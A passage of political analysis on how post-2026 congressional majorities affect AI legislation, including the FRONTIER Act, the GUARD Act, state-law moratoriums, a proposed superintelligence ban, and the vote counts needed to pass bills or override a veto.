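Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the Senate. They could lose 41 votes in the House and still pass a bill there without any Republicans. So Trahan no longer needs Obernolte to pass her version of the FRONTIER Act, although his support would help in the Senate.

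The populists also became much less important to blocking a moratorium on state AI laws. In 2025 Democrats needed a few Republican rebels to stop one, and Bannon could help recruit them. From January 2027 Democratic leaders can refuse to bring a moratorium to a vote. They will likely have more state laws to defend, because Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments.

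Democrats still need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Hawley's bargaining power on a bill depends on how many other Republicans would vote for it. On a chatbot bill, his vote is easy to replace because Democrats could turn to several other Republican cosponsors of the GUARD Act. On mandatory testing of frontier models, his vote is harder to replace, since he was the only continuing Republican senator who had put his name to the Risk Evaluation Act by mid-2026. But that gives him little leverage unless he can bring three other Republicans with him.

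Hawley will have to negotiate over text that someone else wrote. Democrats are bringing much stronger proposals than his, including one from Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Hawley will also lose the subcommittee chairmanship that let him call the "Rogue AI" hearing.

Trump can still veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Even the GUARD Act had only seven Republican sponsors in May, including Hawley and the departing Blackburn.
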